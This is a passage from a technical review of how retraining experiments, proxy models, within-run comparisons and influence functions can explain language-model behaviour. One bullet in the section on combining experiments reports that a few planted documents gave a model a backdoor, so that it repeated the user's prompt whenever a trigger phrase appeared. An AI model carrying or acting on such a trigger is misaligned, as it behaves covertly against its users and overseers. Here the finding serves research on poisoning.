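### How firm the boundaries are

A method that labels each network with the nearest candidate solution produces a label even when no candidate fits. Maps should therefore report both the nearest candidate and its distance from the network. In the Markov-chain experiments, mixtures of the four algorithms matched the networks almost perfectly, so a fifth algorithm is unlikely there. Goddard and colleagues defined their regions by error alone, which doesn't establish what the networks in each region were computing.

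The measure of distance can also change the conclusion. Raventós and colleagues reported that, above their threshold, longer training only brings networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, using a relative measure that is 0 for a purely generalising network and 1 for a purely remembering one:

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (distance to generalising − distance to remembering) ÷ distance between the two]

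Suppose the two predictors are 0.5 apart, and a network's distance from generalising falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while its distance from remembering falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The network has moved closer to generalising, yet its relative distance has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. Both descriptions are accurate. Wurgaft and colleagues' examples also have only 256 or 512 tasks. Raventós and colleagues' own small network drifted back towards remembering in that range, so the examples do not refute a claim about much larger numbers of tasks.

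Some boundaries called phase transitions are gradual. With a fixed amount of training, Raventós and colleagues saw a smooth crossover, which they inferred would become sharp with unlimited data. Goddard and colleagues separated good from bad performance at an error of 0.01, and a different cut-off would have moved their boundaries. Gibson and colleagues have better evidence of a sharp boundary, at 94 chains, because individual networks fell on one side or the other.

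The solution a network learns under a given condition can also change as training continues. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a simplified model trained on 10 tasks got worse at new tasks as training went on, while one trained on 100 kept improving. Chan and colleagues had already seen some networks lose part of their in-context learning ability. Researchers who claim that a condition produces generalisation should therefore report how long they trained the network, and preferably train it for longer to check whether the skill lasts.

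All these maps come from small transformers trained on artificial data, where researchers can count the tasks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Even with such a measure, a threshold of 94 chains or 16,000 regression tasks would not apply to language models, since changing a network's width alone can move a boundary sixteenfold. The direction of an effect is more likely to transfer than the threshold at which it appears, and researchers can test this by varying the diversity of real text at several model sizes.

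## Model suites and small stand-ins for large models

Phase diagrams need hundreds of training runs, which few groups can afford for anything but small networks. The usual estimate of the arithmetic in one language-model run is

FLOPs = 6 × N × D

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each weight and token, the computer does about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the correction.

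A real training run can be used to convert operations into dollars. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training a model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or 1.38 million processor-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens. The formula then gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 8.5 × 10¹⁷ per processor-hour. In mid-October 2026, renters paid about $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a price of $2.82, close to what renters paid.

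At $2.74 an hour, the invented experiment with two recipes and 20 seeds for each would cost:

| Weights | Training tokens | Operations per run | H100-hours per run | One run | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 15 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 16 | $43 | $1,700 |
| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 850 | $2,300 | $93,000 |
| 8.3 billion | 500 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 29,000 | $80,000 | $3.2 million |
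| 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | $3.8 million | $151 million |

The middle rows match two models in *Hubble* (2025), a suite for studying memorisation. Each extra recipe requires 20 more runs. A map with 480 networks, like the one Goddard and colleagues made, would cost about $1.1 million with the 1.2-billion-weight model.

These are low estimates, partly because small models often leave processors idle some of the time. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) needed about 820,000 H100-hours for 1,050 models with at most a billion weights, far more than this rate implies. Newer processors do more in an hour but also cost more. According to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026.

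### Using models that someone else has trained

A model suite lets many researchers use the same set of training runs. Pythia, the source of the ten-seed models in several experiments above, is good for studying size and training time because each model has 154 public checkpoints and models of all sizes saw the same text in the same order, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains. DataDecide varies the text instead. Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it goes, has released several sets of models. One set, Delphi, follows a single recipe over a wide range of computing budgets and is described in Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the Delphi models. In another set, every model has the same computing budget, so the larger ones are trained on less text. Marin offers 85 to 88 of these models for each of three text collections.

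| Suite | What varies | What stays the same | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Size, from 14 million to 12 billion weights | Text, text order, tokenizer | Do larger models learn a skill earlier? |
| DataDecide | 25 data recipes, 14 sizes, 3 seeds | Tokens per weight, and settings at each size | Does removing code or Reddit posts affect a skill? |
| Delphi | Compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, with several seeds at the top | Mixture of text, and the rule for choosing settings | Does a property change smoothly with compute? |
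| Marin's matched-compute models | Size and text collection | Compute within each group | For a given budget, is it better to have more weights or more text? |

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used 255 matched-compute models to study whether the gap in performance between different kinds of text grows or shrinks with scale.

The OLMo models are most useful for checking results from other suites. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, along with their code, data, checkpoints and logs. A researcher can check whether a pattern from Pythia holds in these models, or rerun the recipe with one change. But OLMo 2 differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so if it lacks a property that Pythia has, any of these differences could be the reason.

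*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) combined several suites to study the order in which models acquire skills. It included two 7-billion-weight models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal, because Amber learned mostly from ordinary language and Crystal from a mixture with much more code.

A suite's checkpoints can be too far apart to answer some questions. SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed within the first 5 billion tokens, so checkpoints this far apart would miss the whole process.

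A suite may also vary something other than its labels suggest. Some PolyPythias models are labeled "weight-seed", which implies that they differ in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released versions vary neither the starting weights nor the data order. These models differ from the original because Adam's running averages kept a first gradient that depended on the seed. The researchers therefore trained new models with 160 million weights and different starting weights. Because they used 8 processors and the original run had used 32, they also retrained the original twice, with older and newer software. Without these controls, they could have mistaken an effect of the equipment for an effect of the starting weights.

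The choice of processor may have little effect on a model's average scores. *OLMo* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-weight model with the same recipe on AMD and NVIDIA processors gave nearly identical results after 2 trillion tokens, even though the batch sizes differed slightly.

### One comparison across architecture, data and size

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) combines existing models with newly trained ones to test whether language models go through the same stages as they learn to predict words. The researchers used Pythia for its range of sizes and a set of GPT-2 models trained on a different text. No suite offered checkpoints from architectures other than transformers, so they also trained 18 small models using Pythia's transformer architecture, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV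 process text one token after another. The researchers trained all three architectures with the same six seeds and on the same text in the same order.

Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, they compared the models' word probabilities with three simple predictors, using

log p(word) ≈ a × log(frequency) + b × log(five-word probability) + c × similarity + constant

The five-word probability comes from counting how often the word follows the preceding four in the training text. Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it.

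In every model, a rose sharply at first, as the model learned which words are common. Then a fell while b rose, and eventually both stabilized. At the peak of a, the formula explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Later it explained less, but still at least half, even in the largest models.

The comparison between architectures is well controlled, because the 18 new models differed in little else. The comparison between training texts is weaker, because the models trained on different texts also differed in batch size and training length. These extra differences are less of a problem for the finding that the models share stages, since a confounding factor can't easily explain why models that differ in many ways behave alike. But they make the differences in timing hard to interpret. Larger Pythia models reached the stages earlier than smaller ones, while the larger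 GPT-2 models reached them later, and the reason can't be determined from the existing models.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may produce the stages. That fits the results, but the comparison didn't test it, because every model was trained on this task. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

### How far a small model can stand in for a large one

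If no suite contains the right comparison, researchers can make the change in a proxy model, a version of the model they care about that is smaller or trained for less time. They then assume the effect is similar in the large model, or at least has the same sign.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption for changes in training data. They trained models of several sizes on ten sets of text, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data-selection methods. They then checked, on six test collections, whether the sets that gave small models a low error also gave a low error in models with 760 million weights.

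Models with 57 million weights predicted the large models' results well, although their training took 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million weights, which took 370 times less compute, predicted the results well on four of the six collections but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. These smallest models took so much less compute because they trained on less text as well as having 19 times fewer weights.

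A proxy can be informative even if it cannot do the task. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, some small models picked the right answer no more often than chance, but their errors tracked those of the large model. This is possible because a model can assign more probability to the right answer without ranking it above the wrong ones.

The experiment used only ten sets of text, and sources this different probably produce large effects. Small differences may be harder to predict. In another experiment, the researchers used proxies to choose training documents, and the benefit began to fall once the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's compute.

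Magnusson and colleagues compared more recipes, 25 in all, some of them close variants. They measured how often a small model puts a pair of recipes in the same order as models with a billion weights, averaged over three seeds. Models with 150 million weights, which need about 2% of the compute, ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly. They got about 60 pairs wrong, compared with the 150 expected by chance.

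The accuracy of the small models' predictions varied widely between tests. On an easy science quiz, they could predict the ranking with 100,000 times less compute than the large models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were reliable only with nearly as much compute as the large models used. A proxy does best when scores vary widely between recipes but little between seeds. The researchers tried eight ways of fitting a curve through several model sizes, and none beat using the ranking at one size.

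### When identical settings are not a fair control

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that small experiments can also mislead because the learning rate can change which dataset gives the better model. They trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version of DCLM with more of the repeated text removed. DCLM gave the better model at one learning rate, but the other version did at a slightly higher rate. Both rates were ordinary choices, and the ranking reversed on both prediction error and the average score across five tests.

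The reason is visible in a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in error on the test text is approximately

change ≈ −η × (alignment) + ½ × η² × (curvature)

Alignment measures how well the training text pushes the weights in a direction that also helps on the test text. Curvature measures how much the step loses by going too far. As an invented example, suppose text A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 4, and text B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the change is −0.0098 for A and about −0.0080 for B, so A is better. At η = 0.2, it is −0.12 for A and −0.14 for B, so B is better. The two texts have different best learning rates, and comparing them at any single rate favours one of them.

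Developers normally tune a large model's settings to the text they have chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that texts should be compared by the best result each can give. Finding those results takes many runs, even with small models, so they propose training the small models with a very small learning rate, η, instead. The second term then nearly disappears, and the ranking depends mostly on alignment.

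They tested this on 23 data recipes and tuned the larger models separately for each. They measured agreement between small and large models by rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the recipes identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model at learning rates below 0.0001. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. Its largest models had a billion weights, so it is still unclear whether the remedy works for much larger ones.

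The remedy also suits only some questions. It ranks texts by the error of the models trained on them, and a model trained at a tiny learning rate may never develop the skill or structure a researcher wants to explain. The learning rate can also affect which structures form. In one network that learned to navigate from images, hexagonal grid patterns formed only at a low rate.

The wider lesson is that keeping every setting identical does not always make a comparison fair. Let A and B be two recipes and s the settings. A researcher could measure either of these:

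- with the same settings: error(B, s) − error(A, s)
- with each recipe at its best: lowest error(B) − lowest error(A)

The first comparison isolates the effect of the change under particular settings, which is often what an explanation needs. But if the altered network lacks a property, it may have trained badly at a learning rate chosen for the original. This probably explains the conflicting results for DynamicTanh. The second comparison avoids this problem but lets more than one thing differ between the networks. If the two comparisons disagree, the effect of the change depends on the settings, and researchers should report that.

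Allen-Zhu took the second approach in November 2026 to test an added component called Canon layers, using 64 models in three sizes. Models of the same size shared their training tokens, data order, seed and tokenizer, but each was tuned separately, including those without Canon layers. Tuning only the new design would have given it an unfair advantage. Picking the best of several runs also favours lucky ones, so the final comparison should ideally use fresh seeds.

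### Four ways a cheaper experiment can go wrong

König and colleagues argue that there is no free way to approximate a large experiment. Whatever researchers save in compute, they pay for in assumptions, some of which they cannot test. To sort these assumptions, they borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences. Suppose that small models do worse on a quiz about social situations when their training text contains no Reddit posts:

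- Statistical validity: would the difference remain with more seeds and more questions?
- Internal validity: did removing the posts cause it, or did something else change too?
- External validity: would the same thing happen in the large model that the researchers care about?
- Construct validity: does the quiz measure social understanding, and does the removal represent the change they meant to study?

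Proxy models do well on the first two, because researchers can train many of them with proper controls. Their weak point is external validity. Small runs alone cannot establish that a result carries over to larger models, so researchers have to train at least a few of those too.

Public models from different families can be as large as the ones in question, but nobody assigned their recipes at random, so comparisons between them have weaker internal validity. Newer models, for instance, may score better partly because their training text matches popular tests more closely. Combining many families gives more data but averages over effects that may differ between them. Models within one suite are safer to compare because their makers deliberately held most things constant.

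Researchers can also keep the large model and use a treatment that needs less compute. Most commonly, they fine-tune a finished model on some text instead of adding the text to pretraining, which can threaten construct validity. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model repeatedly on the same private documents, then test whether it reveals them. In pretraining, a model typically sees a document once and may forget it as training continues. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so these experiments tend to overstate how much a pretrained model would leak. A developer who relied on them might accept a worse model to prevent a leak that was already unlikely.

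Fine-tuning is a suitable treatment when the question is about fine-tuning, as in Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code, but their result does not show what the same code would do if it were scattered through pretraining. A late change sometimes has much the same effect as an early one, as with Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI. But in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, suppressing knowledge late was a poor substitute for never teaching it. Researchers therefore have to check each substitution of a late change for an early one against real retraining, at least at a small scale.

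Using an outcome that takes less compute to measure can cause the same problem. For example, some researchers estimate a model's score on a long test from its answers to a few of the questions. König and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates fail for the most capable models, which are often the ones that matter most.

### Abilities that small models lack

A small model cannot show what affects an ability that appears only in larger ones. How serious this problem is depends partly on what is measured. In Delphi, accuracy on standard tests stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations, a run costing roughly $3,200 at the rate above, but the probability of the correct answer improves smoothly well before that. Magnusson and colleagues used such probabilities to predict rankings on two programming tests. Accuracy in small models was useless for predicting them, but the probabilities put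 about 80% of pairs in the right order. Using probabilities instead of accuracy did not help with two mathematics tests.

In other cases the small model lacks something the skill requires. A standard one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, so even a finer measurement of it would not show how the training text affects them. Zhao and colleagues' results on addition fall in between, since some small models learned the skill but most did not. A researcher could study addition in small models by training them from many random seeds and counting how many learn it.

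Forecasts of a large model's overall error have become very accurate. Marin predicted the final error of the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion weights, to within 0.2% using runs that took 300 times less compute, and published the forecast in advance. However, Marin forecast the error for only one recipe, and explaining a property requires predicting the difference between two. The gate that Qiu and colleagues added after normalization lowered the error by only about 0.3%. If the forecasts with and without the gate were each wrong by 0.2% in opposite directions, they could reverse that result. König and colleagues also note that such forecasts often fail when the mixture of training text changes, as it does in a data ablation.

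Checking a result in a larger model is expensive. Training one pair of models with 8.3 billion weights costs about $160,000, more than all 40 runs of the 1.2-billion-weight model combined. As the invented example showed, one pair is also weak evidence, even if the effect is just as strong in the larger model.

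## Many experiments in one run, and estimates without retraining

A group that can afford only one altered run of a large model can still get several results from it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, a public model with 1.5 billion weights, from the same starting weights on 210 billion tokens of almost the same text in the same order. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the text. Training took 15 days on eight H100 processors, which costs about $7,900 at the price used for the earlier estimates. Ten separate runs would have cost ten times as much.

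Each experiment changed a small part of the text and measured a closely related outcome. One added documents about invented entities, such as a Martian government, to find out how often a model has to read a fact before it learns it. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how well the model knew the facts and adjusted how often they appeared. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly. Another experiment replaced 0.09% of the text with arithmetic word problems. The model became much better at these problems, and slightly better at problems with more steps than any it had trained on.

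The original OLMo-2-1B was the control for all ten experiments. The additions hardly changed the model's general performance. The model trained with them had an error of 2.6100 on unseen text, compared with 2.6088 for the original, and an accuracy of 55.15% on 10,000 held-out test questions, compared with 55.51%. Bordt and Pawelczyk also repeated the design with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights.

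### Whether the experiments disturb one another

Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings:

- Test questions in the training text inflated the model's score, by about 1 percentage point after 4 repetitions and 19 after 144, and the model forgot part of this advantage as training continued.
- The model memorised strings of rare tokens more easily than strings of random ones.
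- It completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although it had never seen those passages verbatim.
- A small number of planted documents taught it to repeat a user's prompt whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase.
- Its error on a batch of text fell just after it trained on the batch, and most of the improvement then faded.

These replications matched the earlier patterns but not the exact numbers. For example, the model forgot individual batches faster than in the earlier study. So an interaction that changed the size of an effect without removing it could have gone unnoticed. Of the other five experiments, three were new and two have no published results.

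Bordt and Pawelczyk define what it would mean for the experiments not to interact. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, the result of an experiment depends only on whether the run includes that experiment. The average of Yᵢ with all ten experiments, minus its average with none, then gives the same treatment effect as a separate run would. Ten experiments can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so nobody can check the definition by training every combination.

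The researchers instead looked for interactions by training an existing checkpoint for another 100 steps, with about 1% of the text taken from one experiment, and then measuring the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and once for all of them together. In the resulting table, an interaction appears as an effect of one experiment's text on another's outcome.

To check that the test could detect interactions, they tried it on popular benchmarks, which often contain similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science quiz, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, and the same held for models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

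A hundred steps may be too few to reveal interactions that build up slowly. The method also could not be used for the experiment on word-for-word completion, which requires certain passages to be absent throughout training, because the checkpoint had already been trained on them.

Some experiments cannot share a run. If Tice and colleagues had tested their filter and their added documents only together, they would have missed the large effect of filtering alone. A run also has only one architecture and one optimizer, so changes to either affect every other experiment in it. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend combining experiments in one run for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data.

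### Comparing texts before and after training

An ordinary run already contains some useful comparisons, because it uses different texts at different times and leaves others out. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

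effect = (trained after − trained before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

Each term is the model's average score on a group of texts, where a higher score means better prediction. Suppose the score on one batch rises from 40 to 46 when the model trains on it, while the score on held-out texts rises from 43 to 45. The estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4. Comparing only the later scores would give a smaller estimate, 46 − 45 = 1, because the held-out texts were easier from the start and scored 3 points higher before training.

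The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model's score on the batch would have risen by as much as its score on the held-out texts did. This assumption would fail if, for example, the held-out texts contained more computer code and the model was improving fastest on code. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is a safe assumption here.

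Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using 14,300 training texts, 2,000 held-out texts and 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and forgot less, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the texts, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent ones. Memorisation in a model with 410 million weights predicted well when the largest model would memorise.

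The researchers suspect that late texts last longer because the learning rate falls during training and smaller steps overwrite less. These runs cannot confirm this, because later texts always came with a lower learning rate. Separating the effects of timing and learning rate would take another run with a different schedule.

### Words on either side of a cutoff

A tokenizer's vocabulary provides another comparison. A program builds the vocabulary by adding pieces of words one at a time, in an order based on how often they occur or how strongly their parts go together, and stops at a fixed number. The model receives "hello" as one token if it is in the vocabulary, and otherwise may receive "he" followed by "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much more probability a model gives a string of letters when the string has its own token.

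Comparing all the strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading, because the ones inside are generally more common. But a string that narrowly made the list should differ little from one that narrowly missed it. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity, which fits

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × (1 if in the vocabulary, otherwise 0)

Here f is a straight line describing the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. The method assumes continuity, meaning the average would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if the vocabulary had not ended there.

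In a model with 57 million weights and a vocabulary of about 32,000, the log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside. The jump of 2.88 means a string is between 17 and 18 times as likely if it has its own token. In a model with 850 million weights, the jump was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates used a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff. They were unstable with fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Strictly, they apply only near the cutoff, though the researchers think they extend further because the fitted line was almost flat.

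### One set of weights for every text

König and colleagues point out a rarely discussed weakness of these within-run comparisons. Every training text changes weights that the model also uses for all the other texts, including the held-out ones, whereas in a medical trial one patient's pill normally has no effect on another patient.

This can bias the estimates. If training on a batch raises its own score by 4 points and the held-out score by 1, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 3. That may be the right measure of memorisation beyond ordinary learning, but it is not the full effect of the batch. Giving "hello" its own token also means that "he" and "llo" appear less often in training, which could change how well the model predicts other words made from them.

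Both methods also produce averages, over a batch or over strings near the cutoff, so they do not identify which individual documents produced a particular behaviour.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions try to answer that question for every training example without retraining. Removing an example from a set of N means reducing its weight in the average training error from 1/N to zero. The method works out what would happen if someone reduced that weight very slightly, then assumes that the effect of full removal is proportional. The calculation has four steps:

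1. Find gᵢ, the slope of the error on example i with respect to each of the model's weights. At the end of successful training, the slopes from all the examples cancel out.
2. Reduce the example's share slightly. Its slope no longer fully cancels the others, so the weights with the lowest total error are now somewhere else.
3. Work out how far away they are, using H, a table that describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. The same push moves the weights further where the curve is flat.
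4. Multiply by q, which describes how the behaviour f depends on each weight.

Put together, the estimated effect of removing example i is

f(without i) − f(with i) ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

The estimate is accurate for a very simple model. Suppose the model is a single number w, fitted to 100 numbers with the error ½(w − x)². The best w is their average, say 5. To estimate the effect of removing a 9, we use H = 1, q = 1 and gᵢ = 5 − 9 = −4, which gives a change in w of −4 ÷ 100 = −0.04. The average of the other 99 numbers is (500 − 9) ÷ 99 = 4.9596, so the actual change is −0.0404.

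In their study of memorisation, Lesci and colleagues list the conditions this method requires. The error must have a single minimum and curve upwards in every direction there, and training must have reached it. Language models usually meet none of these conditions. Their error has many minima, and developers stop training before reaching one. Retraining without one example may lead towards a different minimum, since tiny early differences grow during training. Researchers also have to approximate H, because even for a model with 67 million weights it would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

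For a deep network, the result is therefore better read as an estimate of how the finished model would respond to a slight change in an example's weight, which can differ greatly from the effect of never training on the example. If 1,000 sentences teach the same rule, removing any one may change nothing, even though removing all of them eliminates the skill. Adding up 1,000 separate estimates can miss the effect of removing them all.

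### Checking the estimates against retrained models

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid these assumptions by retraining many times. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, then fit a formula such as

predicted outcome = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c_N z_N

where zᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example i and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient cᵢ estimates how much that example contributes on average. The formula can predict the outcome for subsets that nobody has trained on, but fitting it takes far too many runs for a large language model.

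Researchers can also use retrained models to check influence functions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) retrains 100 models, each on half of the data, then adds up the influence estimates for each model's half and tests whether the totals rank the models in the same order as their actual errors. Checking single examples is harder, because the random seed can easily affect a model more than one text does. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on only 50 text sequences that takes 2,550 training runs. It uses 50 seeds, and each seed requires one run on the full data and 50 runs that each leave out one sequence.

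In October 2026, Dai and colleagues checked much larger groups in grammar experiments that removed 60,000 influential sentences for each of 15 phenomena. They started with five models of 67 million weights each, trained on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in the same order but from different starting weights. For each phenomenon, they used a filter to keep direct examples in the training data, retrained each model from its original starting weights, and tested it on sentence pairs they had not used to calculate influence.

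As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. The table gives accuracy for four of the phenomena, averaged over the five models:

| Example of a correct sentence | Full text | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress crumples" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| "Carl cures those horses" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
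| "Only Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 75 comparisons, by an additional 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the phenomenon for which the researchers had chosen the sentences, but by only 0.3 points on the others. Removing sentences chosen because they shared vocabulary with the test did not have the same effect.

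The estimates therefore ranked large groups of sentences usefully, but the experiment did not test whether they predict the size of an effect or the importance of a single sentence. A model that knew nothing about a rule should score about 50%, so one that scores 6% has learned to prefer the wrong sentence. Removing the text that most favours the correct answer leaves text that favours the wrong one, which can reverse a weak preference. This may be why the largest drops in accuracy were mostly in phenomena that the original models had barely learned.

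Some of the "indirect" sentences were actually direct examples that the filter missed because they used words outside its lists. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three ways to approximate H and found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question.

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for the check. Together with the five original models, these took about 5,700 H100-hours, worth about $15,600 at the same hourly price as before. Calculating the influence estimates took only 190 hours on less powerful processors. Influence functions are therefore a good way to choose which sentences to remove, and retraining can then test the choice.

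Researchers can also design a model so that they can remove any example's influence exactly. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, did this with image generators that average the outputs of several networks, each trained on a different part of the data. Four networks can cover six sources of data if each source goes to a different pair. To remove a source, a researcher switches off its pair, and every other source still has at least one network left. The number of networks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources. However, switching off a pair also weakens the influence of most other sources, and the method cannot explain an ordinary network already trained on all the data.

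### Comparing models that others have published

Researchers can avoid training models by collecting published ones and looking for relationships between their recipes and their scores. Newer models reach a given test score with much less computing power than older ones, but they tend to differ in both architecture and training data, so it is hard to tell which is responsible.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose models score 50 with old data and 60 with new data, and the architecture makes no difference. If 80% of models with the old architecture used old data and 80% of those with the new one used new data, the averages are:

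- old architecture: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52
- new architecture: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 60 = 58

The new architecture appears to add 6 points. Comparing only models trained on the same kind of data would give the correct answer of zero, but developers often keep their data secret, even when they publish a model's weights. Few large models are fully documented, and a training mixture can have thousands of components, so researchers cannot adjust for everything that differs.

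Developers also choose which models to release, and König and colleagues identify this choice as a separate source of bias. If developers publish only models that score well, they will publish a model with a weak architecture only when something else, such as its data, was unusually good. Architecture and data would then be related among published models even if developers had combined them at random.

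One partial remedy is to give all the models some of the same training. König and colleagues describe a study in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned old and new models on data relevant to a test before comparing them. This reduces the advantage of models whose original training already included such data, and it helped to show that this earlier training explains much of the apparent progress. But the scores then measure how well each model adapts to the test after extra training, rather than what it learned from its original training.

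## What a difference between training runs shows about cause

Suppose a retraining experiment with enough seeds and fair controls shows that removing one ingredient from the recipe makes a property much rarer. Saying that the ingredient causes the property could mean that networks need the ingredient to develop the property, that the ingredient is enough to produce it, or only that the ingredient makes a difference in this recipe. The experiment can support one of these claims and leave the others open.

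### Causes as things that change the effect

According to interventionist accounts, X causes Y only if changing X in the right way would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because moving the needle would not bring on a storm. Woodward (2015) defends this account as a contribution to scientific method, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is. It suits retraining well because researchers change the training recipe.

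The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for changing X in the right way:

- The intervention alone determines X.
- The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by such a route also brings about the intervention.
- The other causes of Y stay as they were, except those that lie between X and Y.

Researchers who edit a training recipe themselves can easily meet the first and third conditions. Comparisons of published models often fail the third because architecture and data tend to change together.

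The second condition is harder to meet. Changes to a recipe have side effects, such as making individual words rarer or changing the pictures along with the task. A control run that loses an equal amount of random text has some of these side effects without the change under test. It works like a placebo, which can help patients because they expect it to work, even though it contains no drug. If several things changed and no control separates them, the researchers can conclude that the changes together made a difference, but not which of them did.

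An altered network may lack a property only because the alteration made it learn poorly. If the unaltered control is undertrained, an alteration can also seem to create a property that it only makes appear sooner. Olsson and colleagues would have risked this mistake if they had stopped training after their models with altered keys acquired in-context learning but before the ordinary deeper models did. Longer training guards against both mistakes. Comparing networks with equal prediction error also helps, but those networks may have had different amounts of training.

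An effect of zero can also hide two effects that cancel. Suppose that X affects Y directly and also through Z:

Z = bX

Y = aX + cZ

If X affects Y both directly and through Z, raising X by 1 changes Y by a + bc, where a is the direct effect and bc is the effect through Z. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = −2, the total is zero, although both routes are active. Researchers can detect the direct route by holding Z fixed while they change X. Effects could cancel in a similar way in training. In Chen and colleagues' versions of BERT, syntactic attention helped with grammar but also competed with another useful strategy. If the benefit and the cost had been equal, suppressing syntactic attention would have made no overall difference.

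### One needed part of a sufficient set

Many causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gives the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right place. The short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

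Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient. The effect occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y

where A is the cause, X is whatever else completes its set, and Y stands for all the other sufficient sets.

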